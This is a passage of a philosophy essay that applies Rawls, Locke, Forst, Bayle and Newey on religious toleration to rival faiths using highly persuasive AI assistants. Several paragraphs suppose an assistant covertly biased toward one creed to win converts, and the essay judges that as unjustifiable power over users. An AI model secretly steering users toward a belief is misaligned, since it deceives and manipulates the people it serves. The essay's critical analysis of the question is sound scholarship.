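Rawls offers a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on the drawbacks of using force or its chances of success. He thinks careful, honest people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality because the evidence is complicated and their different experiences lead them to weigh it differently. He calls these sources of disagreement the "burdens of judgment". In a democracy, political power belongs to all citizens equally, so it is unreasonable for some of them to use it to impose a doctrine that others have good grounds to doubt.

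A believer can accept Rawls's argument for toleration without doubting her own religion. Pope Boniface VIII declared in 1302 that there is no salvation outside the Church. Rawls argues that it is unreasonable to enforce this doctrine on citizens who disagree, but he does not claim that it is false.

In his 1997 article *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls considers a society of rival faiths with roughly equal power. Its constitution might look much like that of the United States and protect everyone's religious liberty, yet each faith might honour it only as a pact to keep the peace. Rawls wants citizens to "give up forever the hope" of establishing their own religion. His test is whether a group would still support equal liberty if it became dominant. A group that suddenly acquired an 80% method would face this test.

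Rawls also explains how a truce could turn into something better. Trust grows as each side sees the other keep its word. Most people have not worked out exactly how their religion bears on politics, so they can come to value the constitution for itself and adjust their religion later if the two conflict. Rawls expects this to take generations. A truce that holds because nobody is good at conversion provides that time, but rapid progress in persuasion could cut it short.

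The American philosopher Gerald Gaus objects that free reasoning leads to reasonable disagreement about most political questions, as well as about religion and the good life. If so, Rawls's political principles are also open to reasonable doubt, and enforcing them seems oppressive by his own standard. The two groups might well disagree reasonably about AI persuasion. One might regard an assistant that favours its creed as free speech, while the other regards it as an assault on the mind. Rawls could reply that a few basic liberties are much harder to doubt than most political proposals. That reply seems to work against imprisoning heretics, but less clearly against a biased assistant.

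Locke's argument also covers less than the two groups need, because it limits only the state's coercive power. A church that uses its own AI to win converts, without any help from the law, is not obviously using that power. *Public Reason Revisited* asks citizens to support a free constitution even if their faith declines under it, so a group that lost members to honest argument would have no complaint.

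### Forst on the duty to justify power

The German philosopher Rainer Forst (2019), in *Toleration, power and reason*, distinguishes two conceptions of toleration. Under the permission conception, an authority lets a minority live by its faith on terms the authority sets. His examples are the Edict of Nantes and the English Toleration Act of 1689. Louis XIV's revocation of the edict shows that such permission lasts only as long as the authority wants it to. Under the respect conception, citizens who disagree deeply still regard one another as equals, and accept that the rules they share must rest on reasons nobody can reasonably reject.

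Forst bases this on a duty of justification. People who live under common rules owe one another reasons for them, and "my religion is true" is not enough, because others can reasonably doubt it. The reasons must also be reciprocal, so nobody may claim a right that they deny to others. If one group wants schools to use an AI assistant that favours its creed, it has to accept the other group's assistant on the same terms. If it refuses, as it usually will, it cannot justify its own demand, however well its assistant persuades.

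Forst takes this idea from Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant and contemporary of Locke. Bayle argued that if each side may judge its actions by its own creed, it can describe any crime as a pious deed. People therefore need a common language in which forced conversion is an injustice, whoever does it. Without one, Forst says, toleration can be no more than permission or a modus vivendi, which depends on who holds power.

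This duty applies to AI persuasion more easily than Rawls's argument does, at least when a group controls something that everyone uses. Someone who secretly biases a shared assistant is exercising power over its users, and cannot offer them a justification without revealing the bias. The duty gives less guidance on a campaign that a group runs openly with its own resources, where the dispute is about whether the AI's arguments leave people free to reject them.

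The British philosopher Glen Newey doubted that any such standard could be neutral in the conflict. He thought there would always be "reasonable disagreements about what is reasonable". A fundamentalist who wants to ban homosexuality might say that nobody has given *him* an acceptable reason for keeping his convictions out of the law. Newey suspected that opponents who called this objection unreasonable were passing off their own values as impartial.

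Forst replies that Newey himself distinguishes reasonable disagreements from unreasonable ones, and so must have some idea of what reason is. Anyone who calls a persecutor unreasonable needs an account of reason that is more than one party's opinion. This is a fair answer to Newey, but it shows only that critics of persecution need a standard, not that Forst's is correct. Reciprocity is a good candidate, because even persecutors usually object to being persecuted.

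A group that rejects reciprocity can still attack, and Forst admits that unreasonable people may win politically. Williams, in Heyd's collection, therefore wanted toleration to have several supports, including scepticism about fanatics, the memory of the harm intolerance had done, and enough power to remind extreme groups that they would have to settle for coexistence. A group with an 80% method might no longer have to settle for coexistence. Its rivals would then have to rely on it already believing that it owed them restraint.
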